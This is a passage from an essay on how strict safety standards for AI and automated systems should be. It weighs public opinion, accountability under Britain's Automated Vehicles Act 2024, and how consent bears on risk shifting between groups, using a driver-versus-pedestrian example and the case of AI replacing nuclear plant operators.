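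Popular opinion doesn't settle what the standard ought to be. If people demand more of machines because they dislike them, a regulator who meets that demand will let people die to satisfy the dislike. But if the regulator ignores it, one well-publicised crash may turn the public against the technology, which could also lead to deaths. The surveys help estimate that risk, but they are much less useful for deciding how many errors an AI system in a control room may make, since none of the respondents were thinking about such a system.

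### Who answers for an error, and who agreed to the risk

A technician who leaves a valve shut can be questioned, retrained and, in a bad case, dismissed or prosecuted. Many people feel that a machine's error leaves nobody to blame. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 addresses this by requiring a company to take responsibility for how an authorised vehicle drives. A person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives itself.

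Accountability is a good reason to name someone who must answer for the machine before it starts work, but a weaker reason to demand that it err less often than a person. Even if the machine erred a tenth as often, someone would have to decide who is liable for the remaining errors, and a clear decision would be just as valuable if the machine erred as often as a person.

Consent does bear on the number, because the total can stay the same while the risk shifts from one group to another. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 60 car occupants and 40 pedestrians a year, and automated cars would kill 40 occupants and 60 pedestrians. The total is 100 either way, so the cars pass a parity test. But the pedestrians' risk would rise by half, without their consent and without the benefit of being driven. GAMAB allows this because it applies only to the total. A regulator can prevent it by requiring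 that no group exposed to the risk ends up worse off, which is a stricter form of parity and requires separate counts for each group.

People who live near a nuclear plant can't individually refuse its risks. A regulator accepts those risks on their behalf when it licenses the plant with a particular arrangement of operators, procedures and safeguards. An owner who replaces the operators with an AI system changes that arrangement and needs the regulator's agreement again, even if every error rate stays the same. The regulator may require more of the AI system than it did of the human operators.
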